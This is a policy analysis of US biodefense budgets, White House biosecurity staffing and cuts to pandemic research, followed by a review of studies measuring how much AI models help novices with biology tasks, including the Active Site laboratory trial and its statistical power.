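Companies have little reason to develop most countermeasures on their own, because governments are almost the only buyers of products such as smallpox drugs and anthrax vaccines. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of biopharmaceutical companies and their laboratory and academic partners, bases its case for predictable federal funding on this lack of a commercial market. Its members stand to receive much of the money, which is a good reason to check their figures, but the point about the market is correct.

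The response to an outbreak of Marburg virus in Ethiopia in November 2025 shows what biodefense spending can buy. No vaccine or treatment for Marburg is licensed, but BARDA had paid to develop an experimental vaccine and an experimental treatment. Ethiopia asked for them on November 21, and the first supplies arrived by the first week of December. A vaccine trial began on December 8 and vaccinated 527 people, then stopped because there were no new cases. The trial produced useful safety data but could not show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

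BARDA was less ready for the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The licensed Ebola vaccines and treatments work against the Zaire species of the virus, and in July 2026 the government was still planning to start developing products against another species, Bundibugyo, as part of its response. Both accounts come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which is also the fullest official estimate of what the country's medical defenses would cost.

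### The multiyear budget of July 2026

The law requires ASPR to publish a five-year budget plan for countermeasures by March 15 each year. It published one in March 2024 but did not publish the next until July 2026. The new plan covers fiscal years 2025 through 2029. For the final three years, it uses the agencies' professional judgment of what they need, which comes to $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat.

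| Fiscal 2027–2029, in billions | Estimated need | If funding stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $33.2 | $5.3 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $6.5 | $2.3 |
| NIH | $10.8 | $10.5 |
| CDC | $2.3 | $1.2 |
| Food and Drug Administration | $0.7 | $0.7 |
| **Total** | **$53.5** | **$20.0** |

BARDA accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports the same totals but lists a 388 percent increase for the CDC, whereas the plan's figures work out to about 90 percent.

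"Flat" here means held at the level the president proposed for fiscal 2026, which was $1.8 billion for BARDA, rather than the level Congress enacted. Holding BARDA at its enacted 2025 level of $2.1 billion would give it $6.4 billion over the three years. That is still less than a fifth of the estimated need, so the choice of baseline matters much less than the estimate.

The professional judgment estimate looks high as a guide to what Congress should spend. BARDA's budget would rise nearly eightfold in one year, to $13.7 billion in 2027, then fall to $8.5 billion and rise again to $11 billion. Few agencies could hire the staff and sign the contracts needed to spend such an increase well. Even the Alliance for Biosecurity, which represents manufacturers, asked for far less. For 2027 it recommended $1.4 billion for BARDA's advanced research, $1 billion for Project BioShield and $410 million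 for pandemic influenza. These are BARDA's main sources of money, and they total $2.8 billion, about a fifth of the estimate. The Alliance may have asked only for what it thought Congress would pass, but Congress is unlikely to provide $13.7 billion if the companies that would win the contracts don't ask for it.

ASPR itself warns that the NIH figures are too high, because the NIH's infectious disease institute no longer treats biodefense as a separate program area. The plan also omits the Defense Department's countermeasure programs and the cost of preparing states and cities to distribute supplies from the stockpile. It would fund only part of what resilience advocates want, since most of the money would go to developing and buying medical products and much less to detection or attribution.

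About 65 percent of the five-year total of $66.9 billion would go to emerging diseases and to products that work against more than one threat. The largest share, $22.5 billion, would fund technologies such as broad-spectrum antivirals, sequencing-based diagnostic tests, and vaccine methods that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new virus. These matter most against an AI-designed pathogen, because nobody can stockpile a vaccine for an organism that doesn't exist yet. BARDA says its current funding does not let it buy products for emerging diseases or support their late-stage development unless they also work against pandemic influenza, an officially recognized threat, or many threats at once.

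Much of the rest would keep existing defenses from lapsing. After BARDA buys the first supplies of a new drug, the stockpile is supposed to replace them as they expire. ASPR expects the annual cost of replacing these products to grow from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029. If the stockpile can't pay, a manufacturer with no other customer may stop production, and the government would lose the drug and the money it spent developing it.

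### What the money would buy against avian influenza

Pandemic influenza is the most expensive single threat in the plan, at $15.65 billion over five years. The government has recent experience responding to influenza. In March 2024 the Department of Agriculture found the H5N1 strain of avian influenza in American dairy cattle, and by September 2025 more than 1,000 herds in 17 states had tested positive. Seventy-one people had confirmed infections between April 2024 and February 2025, and two died. Health departments and the CDC monitored more than 23,300 people who had been near infected animals and found no case of one person infecting another.

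With the extra money, each agency would take on a different part of the problem:

- The NIH would study how the virus spreads and evolves, and would continue testing "universal" vaccines meant to protect against many strains.
- BARDA would pay for faster vaccine production in the United States, home tests, and drugs that health workers and frail patients could take before exposure.
- The stockpile would replace antiviral drugs as they expire.
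- The CDC would watch for new strains and prepare the weakened or modified viruses from which manufacturers make vaccines.

The goal is to have finished vaccine ready to distribute within 12 weeks of a pandemic being declared. Kennedy's withdrawal of BARDA's mRNA money made that target harder to reach, because manufacturers can produce mRNA vaccines faster than traditional ones. The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* explains that advantage and also describes a decline in public trust, which money alone won't reverse and which could leave people unwilling to take a vaccine even if it is ready on time. In surveys by the health research organization KFF, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for information fell from 85 percent in March 2020 to 47 percent in January 2026.

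### Who sets the priorities

Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, an expert on the supply of countermeasures, told CIDRAP that the plan lacks a cohesive course of action. Yadav thinks responsibility is so spread out and coordination so weak that the agencies compete with one another and the government can't set clear priorities. The lack of clear priorities would matter most if Congress provided only part of the money.

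The objection is largely right, although ASPR does rank the threats, with emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections at the top, and shows how spending would be divided under full and flat funding. Congress is likely to choose a figure in between, and would then need to know whether to buy, for example, flu vaccine factories before broad-spectrum antivirals. Four agencies each estimated their own needs, and none has a reason to volunteer for a smaller share.

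ASPR can't settle such questions for the whole government either, because it has no authority over the Pentagon or the Department of Agriculture. Suppose the CDC wants to test dairy workers, but agriculture officials fear that testing would lead farmers to stop reporting sick cows. Neither department can give the other an order. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* quotes a former government official as saying that sometimes "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge". An official who speaks for the president can choose a lead agency, set a deadline and, if necessary, take the dispute to the president.

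The other reason to have a coordinator is budgeting. Congress divides biodefense among several spending bills, so the White House is the best place to compare the benefits of spending more on vaccines or on wastewater testing. The CSIS working group wants an Office of Biopreparedness inside the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security policy, with authority to coordinate the agencies' budgets. The group found that no national biodefense strategy since 1996 has been fully funded or carried out (report reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2026). A coordinator without budget authority would probably produce another strategy that is underfunded or only partly carried out.

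### How the White House lost its biosecurity staff

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, coordinating the agencies and giving senior officials scientific advice. That figure comes from three former officials quoted anonymously in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of Ian Duncan's Washington Post reporting.

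Two units did most of this work: the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the biosecurity directorate of the National Security Council (NSC). The pandemic office opened in 2023 and had 15 employees at its peak. Its staff wrote a playbook for outbreaks and pushed new policies through the agencies. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, led the office and was also the NSC's senior director for biodefense, according to HSToday.

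Both units lost their staff after Trump returned to office. The last pandemic office staff had left by mid-2025, although the law requires the office to exist, as Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* points out. Gerald Parker, who headed the NSC directorate, resigned that summer. Three former officials told Duncan that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The work fell to a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the field and an Air Force doctor.

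The administration disputes the conclusion more than the facts. A White House official told Duncan that the administration's commitment to addressing biological risks from AI was "clear and ongoing", and called Biden's screening policy inadequate despite the staff devoted to it. The official did not address questions about staffing. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. Another spokesperson, Kush Desai, denied to The Straits Times that the country's capacity had shrunk, and pointed to the aid and supplies it had sent to fight Ebola.

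The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* partly defends the reorganization. Presidents have arranged this work in different ways for a century, and a separate pandemic office had split pandemic planning from the rest of biodefense. Moving the work into the NSC was therefore reasonable, but the administration also cut the number of people doing it.

The clearest effect of those cuts is missed deadlines. A former official told NOTUS that the policies on dangerous research and DNA screening were late because the people responsible "keep turning over". The White House eventually issued both, and the tougher terms of NSTM-6 give some support to the official who called the earlier screening policy weak. A small staff can evidently write a demanding policy, but slowly. Policy disagreements may also have caused some of the delay, and the former officials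 who blame staffing are obviously attached to their old offices.

### Appointments and plans since then

The White House has begun to refill the posts. In early July 2026 it put Sara Brenner, formerly of the Food and Drug Administration and on loan from HHS, in charge of the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were experienced and well suited to the work, but that two people could not replace a full staff. Brenner had no employees at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Politico reported in August on another initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official.

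In mid-November Brenner was still in the post and there was no US coordinator for global health security, according to KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*. The National Biodefense Strategy dates from 2022. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council called for a new one, and the White House does not appear to have published one since. The Pentagon is preparing an update to its own biodefense review, according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*.

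Advocates of a larger staff disagree about where to put it. The CSIS group wants a senior directorate at the NSC. The Atlantic Council would put the national security adviser personally in charge, but Marco Rubio, who holds that job, is also secretary of state and would have little time for the work. Sherwood Randall would build a coordinating team at HHS, where it would have more scientists at hand but less power over other departments. An NSC directorate with a say in budgets seems the best of these, because most of the disputes that need settling are between departments.

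Al Mauroni, a frequent critic of biodefense proposals, thinks the debate pays too little attention to the existing system. In *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Mauroni (2026) accuses officials and think tanks of exaggerating the threat and promoting new ideas that "ultimately change nothing". He also mentions a recent agreement between the Pentagon and the NIH to develop countermeasures together, so agencies can sometimes cooperate without White House coordination. His criticism applies well to Sherwood Randall's plan, which would create a trust fund, an industrial reserve, a clinical trials authority and a research institute that someone would have to coordinate. It applies less to restoring the White House staff. A staff of thirty would probably cost less than $10 million a year and could help Congress decide which parts of a $53.5 billion list to buy first.

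## The case for cutting or redirecting biodefense spending

Officials who want to cut or redirect biodefense spending think the old approach failed during Covid-19. The country had pandemic research, a medical stockpile and hospital grants before the pandemic, but still had one of the highest rates of excess deaths in the developed world. These officials make four independent arguments: states and hospitals should pay for more of their own readiness; research money should go to diseases Americans have now; some research on dangerous pathogens creates the risk it is meant to reduce; and some programs perform badly or duplicate others.

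The most detailed official reasons appear in ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, which explains the agency's fiscal 2027 budget request to Congress.

| Program | Proposal | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital Preparedness Program | End | States have had more than 20 years of help and can use their own resources |
| Medical Reserve Corps, a network of local volunteers | End | Duplicates some work of the National Disaster Medical System |
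| Preparedness and Response Innovation | End | Has met many of its original goals |
| National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters | Reduce | States should do more, and federal teams should focus on the greatest needs |
| BARDA's advanced research | Reduce | No specific reason |
| Project BioShield | Reduce | No specific reason |

For the last two, ASPR says only that the remaining money will go to the highest-priority products against all 17 threats that Homeland Security has identified. BARDA's research budget would fall by almost a third, but its target would stay at four newly licensed products a year. That target is a poor measure of the cut's effect, because a drug licensed in 2027 depends mostly on research from earlier years.

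### Leaving readiness to states and hospitals

A March 2025 executive order, "Achieving Efficiency through State and Local Preparedness," is the basis for shifting work to the states. State officials know their hospitals and hazards better than federal officials do, and permanent federal grants give states little reason to spend their own money. ASPR would keep the specialized work that few states could do alone, including running the national stockpile and supporting 13 regional centers that treat patients with diseases such as Ebola. It has also published advice for states that want to build their own stockpiles.

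The hospital grants are small enough that most state governments could replace them if they chose to. They total $240 million a year, or about 70 cents per American, and the average recipient gets less than $4 million. Small states and the Pacific territories would find this harder because they have fewer taxpayers to share the fixed cost of planning and training.

But each state has reason to spend too little, because a hospital that contains an outbreak also protects people in neighboring states, who don't pay for it. ASPR makes a similar point when it writes that disasters "rarely respect state lines" and require coordinated national systems. It also acknowledges "persistent gaps in national readiness, particularly at the state and community level".

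HHS doesn't know which states could manage without the money. In February 2026 GAO examined the hospital program and a related CDC program for health departments, which together awarded almost $900 million in fiscal 2024. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026), GAO found that the programs lacked formal coordination and did not adequately track whether states could respond to an emergency. Because of this lack of data, critics can fairly ask what the grants have achieved, but HHS also can't show that the states are ready to take over. GAO recommended better coordination and data, and HHS agreed.

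The request would also weaken the federal backup for states that fall short. The National Disaster Medical System would pause hiring and keep all its response supplies in Maryland instead of storing some in California, Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. ASPR proposes to end the volunteer corps on the grounds that it duplicates this system, but the same budget would shrink the system. Congress has been skeptical of the plan so far, and kept the hospital grants for fiscal 2026 after the administration proposed ending them.

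### Studying the diseases Americans have now

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, used to divide its work among HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and everything else. *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026) replaced those three priorities with two: the infections that most affect Americans today, and the immune system, including allergies and autoimmune disease. Jeffery Taubenberger is the institute's acting director, and Bhattacharya runs the NIH.

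The three officials argue that common infections already harm tens of thousands of Americans each year, while nobody can accurately predict the next pandemic. Work on common diseases could also help in an emergency. A better seasonal flu vaccine would be useful against a new flu strain, and treatments that act on the patient's immune response might work against an unfamiliar virus. The officials cite NIH research in which 94 percent of deaths involved organisms that existing drugs could kill in the laboratory. They conclude that researchers should study why those patients die anyway, as well as looking for drugs against resistant microbes.

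The new priorities are being put into practice. In February 2026, Nature reported on emails telling staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. Employees told the journal that Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, had also ordered a review of grants in both areas. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget goes to work on emerging diseases and biodefense, according to *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, Scientific American's reprint of the article.

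The officials' main evidence that the old priorities failed is weak. They write that the institute's work neither prevented the Covid pandemic nor spared Americans from high mortality. But a research institute can't stop a virus from spreading, and Bhattacharya himself has blamed much of the country's death toll on chronic disease. If he is right, the death toll is a poor measure of the research's quality. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, told Nature that the institute's earlier basic research had helped make Covid vaccines possible in record time.

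Bhadelia agrees that improving general health matters, since chronic illness raises the risk of dying in a pandemic, but objects to treating this as an alternative to studying new pathogens. General health also offers less protection against some of the agents that worry biodefense planners, such as smallpox and inhaled anthrax, which kill even fit young adults.

Rebuilding this research under a later administration would probably take years. Gronvall told Nature that few other US agencies have the money or facilities to fund basic research on these subjects, so scientists who lose NIAID grants have few alternatives. The NIH had also lost almost 20 percent of its 2024 workforce by February 2026. Funding can be restored in a single budget, but a laboratory that has lost its trained staff and sample collection can't reopen that quickly. The greatest loss would be in specialized work on pathogens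 that infect few Americans. Immunology would suffer less because the new plan supports it.

### Research that may create the danger

Bhattacharya and Memoli make a more radical argument in a November 2025 essay for City Journal. They describe a pandemic "playbook" in which scientists collect unknown pathogens from wildlife, test which ones might infect people (sometimes by modifying them), and develop vaccines and drugs against the most threatening. Each step, in their view, has a serious flaw:

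- **Collection** can expose a researcher to a virus that might otherwise never have reached a human.
- **Laboratory testing** can lead to an accidental release, even when the work doesn't meet the official definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.
- **Stockpiling** produces countermeasures that nobody can test against the disease in people beforehand, aimed at a pathogen that will differ from the one that eventually spreads.

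They add that the playbook pays scientists and manufacturers to exaggerate threats, and write that it may have caused the Covid pandemic.

The first two objections are reasonable grounds for restricting some projects, but not for withdrawing from biodefense research as a whole. Wherever Covid came from, a laboratory accident could do far more harm than an experiment is likely to do good. But Taubenberger and his two co-authors write that most infectious disease research "poses no catastrophic threat to human populations". Much of the institute's biodefense money pays for diagnostics, treatments and monitoring, and some goes to work on radiation and chemicals, which can't cause an epidemic. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research already cuts off funding for the most dangerous experiments.

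The objection to stockpiles is partly right. The 2025 Marburg outbreak in Ethiopia ended before a trial could show whether the experimental vaccine worked, the problem Bhattacharya and Memoli describe. But stockpiled products have sometimes been useful against diseases other than the ones they were made for. ASPR reports that health authorities used smallpox vaccines and antivirals against mpox, which is caused by a related virus. Licensed Ebola vaccines exist because researchers worked on a disease that hardly any Americans had caught.

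The NIH directors' point about unpredictable pathogens is also a good argument for vaccine methods that manufacturers can adapt quickly. Three months before the essay appeared, HHS canceled most of BARDA's work on one of the fastest such methods.

### The canceled mRNA projects

On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. It terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several others, and rejected or canceled proposals from companies such as Pfizer and Sanofi before making awards. It allowed a few projects in their final stages to finish. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports that HHS had already canceled a $766 million contract with Moderna in May for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases.

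Kennedy's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to safer and broader methods, including whole-virus vaccines, that would keep working as viruses mutate. He also claimed mRNA vaccines encourage mutations and prolong pandemics. Health experts replied that viruses mutate with or without a vaccine, according to Avaz's *Ministar zdravstva Kenedi ukinuo finansiranje za razvoj mRNA vakcine*.

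A vaccine's main purpose in a pandemic is to prevent deaths, though Kennedy has a point if the test is whether it prevents infection, because the Covid vaccines did that less well as new variants spread. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, credited the Covid vaccines with saving millions of lives and said the cancellations would lead to deaths, according to BioPharm International (2025). Paul Offit of Children's Hospital of Philadelphia called the vaccines "remarkably safe and effective" in comments to AJMC.

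Speed is the larger issue for biodefense. Makers of traditional vaccines grow viral material in eggs or vats of cells and then purify it. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the patient's body uses to make the viral protein, as Euronews' *آر إف كيه جونيور يسحب 500 مليون دولار من تمويل تطوير اللقاح* (2025) explains. Changing the vaccine's target mainly means changing those instructions. Euronews also quotes Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, as saying he didn't think he had seen a more dangerous public health decision in 50 years.

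The loss is smaller for influenza than for an unknown virus. ASPR still supports cell-based, protein-based and egg-based flu vaccines, and expects American factories to be able to make enough active ingredient for 660 million doses within six months of receiving a new strain. No such factories would be ready to make a vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family.

In early 2026 Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, gave a reason that conflicts with Kennedy's. He said the government did believe in mRNA technology, but companies had earned more than $50 billion from it and "can fund their own research", according to BioSpace's *FDA's Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines*. His argument is fair for products with large markets, such as seasonal Covid vaccines, but it fails for a vaccine against a disease that may never spread, because only governments would buy it.

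Private money has replaced little of what HHS withdrew. Drew Weissman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind the mRNA vaccines, told Undark that the contribution from start-ups and biotech companies was "very minor". The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership, gave Moderna $54 million, about 7 percent of the value of the company's canceled HHS contract. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunization among US officials.

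### Programs with poor records

BioWatch is the best example of a biodefense program that may not be worth its funding. Homeland Security uses this network of air samplers to look for airborne biological attacks, and results can take up to 36 hours. Officials told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) reports that the department had never set the technical standards needed to check that claim, and had tested the equipment only in chambers or with harmless substitutes.

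Attempts to improve BioWatch have gone badly. DHS canceled a faster version in 2014 and dropped a set of upgrades in 2018. GAO warned in its testimony *Opportunities to Address National Strategy and Programmatic Challenges* that a third effort might produce false alarms. DHS later paused that effort, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. GAO's main recommendation was that DHS first establish what the existing system can do, but GAO closed it as not implemented.

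A budget that targeted waste would presumably start with BioWatch. In the fiscal 2026 funding law, Congress dissolved the office that ran the program and moved its work elsewhere in the Department of Homeland Security, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). But the administration's 2027 request would keep funding BioWatch while ending the hospital grants, AFCEA reports.

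GAO has criticized medical countermeasure programs too. In 2022 it found that HHS's planning reports for the stockpile missed most legal requirements and didn't explain the risk of holding too little. From fiscal 2015 through 2021, the department committed nearly $5 billion to countermeasures outside its Covid funding, mostly for anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday. Bhattacharya and Memoli could reasonably cite that as evidence that too much of the money goes to familiar threats. The 2027 request does little to change this. It would still buy smallpox products but end a $10 million BARDA allocation for "Disease X", a name for a pathogen nobody has identified yet. BARDA still plans to fund some tools that work against many threats.

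### Where the savings would go

ASPR's largest proposed increase is for domestic drug manufacturing, under the budget line "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense". The money would maintain a national reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, and help American factories produce antibiotics, intravenous fluids and medical devices. ASPR argues that depending on two foreign sources for more than 95 percent of generic drugs leaves the country vulnerable in an emergency. This is a real security concern. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* pairs the increase with cuts to countermeasures and hospital readiness.

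But manufacturing at home doesn't remove the risk of relying on one large plant. When Hurricane Helene damaged a major intravenous fluid plant in North Carolina in 2024, ASPR helped arrange 98 flights of supplies from foreign factories. Government-backed drug factories have also had problems. After reviewing three centers for making countermeasures, GAO recommended that HHS systematically address known risks in its next manufacturing program.

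The new drug money, about $325 million, would also replace less than half of the roughly $714 million that ASPR proposes to cut from other programs. A reserve of antibiotic ingredients could save lives after an anthrax attack, but it would not help against a new virus for which no drug exists.

The mRNA money is harder to trace. Kennedy said HHS would shift it to better vaccines, but HHS named no projects in its announcement that would receive it. Makary later said the funding had moved to "other causes" and gave rare diseases as an example of research that deserved public support. At NIAID, money that leaves biodefense is supposed to go to research on common infections, allergies and autoimmune disease. That research may greatly benefit patients with those conditions, but only some of it would help in a biological attack.

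## How much AI helps someone trying to make a biological weapon

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much AI models help an attacker, and the case for testing the models depends on the answer. Some think most malicious people have stayed away from biological weapons because they lack the knowledge, so a system that answers expert questions removes the main obstacle. Others think the main barriers are laboratory skill, materials and organization, which a chatbot can't supply.

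Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of the first view, wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", as quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Few people have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the training to do it, and Amodei fears that AI will give the training to people who already have the wish. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between asking one question and searching for the scattered pieces of an answer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said one of them answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public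 information and don't enable real-world harm. Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, emphasizes practical skill. He argues in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells, because someone has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" in a long process that also includes obtaining materials, testing the agent and releasing it. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organization also matters, because past weapons programs depended on teams that could share and keep their know-how.

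The two camps agree on more than it seems. Guerra also reports, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), that her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from capable open-weight models, and she wants stronger controls. Nearly everyone thinks information has some value to an attacker but is not enough by itself. The camps disagree about how many would-be attackers would fail because they lack information that a model could provide.

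### Comparing written plans

The simplest experiment gives two groups the same assignment, lets one use an AI model, and asks experts to grade the plans. RAND did this with 15 teams and published the results in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small gains that could have been due to chance. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI used GPT-4, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

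Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, then ran a much larger study that asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan hypothetical attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 worked on the biological scenario. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased frontier model, and others used a search engine on the first day and revised their work with the model on the second. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed to it.

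The model did not materially improve the biological plans, and it had less effect in biology than in the other three fields. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's criteria. A gain had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans, so a modest but real gain could easily have failed to qualify. Amazon had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, although the same criteria led it to report the radiological problem and add safeguards.

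Anthropic ran a smaller planning trial in 2025, with groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers, of which only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 that year because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It called this a precaution, which is a weaker claim than saying it had shown that the models help.

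*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested novices on biology questions at a computer. The participants were 10 people without scientific backgrounds and 47 with them, and novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the underlying figures at roughly 17 percent correct with AI and 5 percent without. Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, AI-assisted novices scored 28 percent, above the experts' average of 22 percent, but the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices apparently did not get, or did not trust, much of the information the models could have given them.

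### The Active Site laboratory trial

A written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested practical ability in a laboratory, in the largest public experiment of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

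The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

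Participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught participants how to do the tasks, but they received a goal for each one and an inventory of supplies that included things they didn't need. The assessors who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

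| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial's main measure, completion of all three core tasks, showed no benefit from AI. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance among everyone who enrolled and reached it only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

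Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, which might welcome a finding of no effect. But the funders had no authority over the design, and Active Site registered its main measure before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone knew the results by group. The number of participants is a bigger reason for caution than the funding.

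### What a trial of this size could miss

A study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, depends on the number of participants and on how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given them about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

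Only five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes out of 77 to pass the trial's significance test at the usual 5 percent level. With 12 successes, the AI group's completion rate would have been 16 percent, well over twice the internet group's, but the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

If AI doubled a novice's odds of success, the AI group's odds would be 10 to 71, compared with the internet group's 5 to 71. About 12 percent of the AI group would then succeed, or nine or ten people. That is fewer than the 13 needed, so the trial would detect the effect only if chance produced a larger gap. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

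The results put a rough ceiling on the effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks. Their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold improvement. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result, whereas differences are easier to see on individual tasks, where success rates were near 50 percent.

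The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to show that they had no effect. Even a doubling of the success rate would matter for security, because it could double the number of people able to do the work.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and RAND, challenged many readers' conclusion that the result proved laboratory work depends on skills no text can teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which began at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them.

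Many people in the AI group requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had made their failures look like a lack of hands-on skill, because 60 of the 77 people requested materials and the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct, yet only 12 people succeeded at the task. By the new count, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of them also used a suitable method. The models had frequently given incorrect advice. Joe Torres of Active Site told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

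If only those 29 had a realistic chance, the success rate in the laboratory was 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues rightly treat 41 percent as an upper estimate, because people who caught the models' mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. As a rough upper bound, if all 60 had received and followed correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. They would still have had to complete the other two core tasks.

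The analysis explains the result differently but doesn't change it. If poor advice was a large part of the problem, better models can fix that part, but they mostly can't fix clumsy technique.

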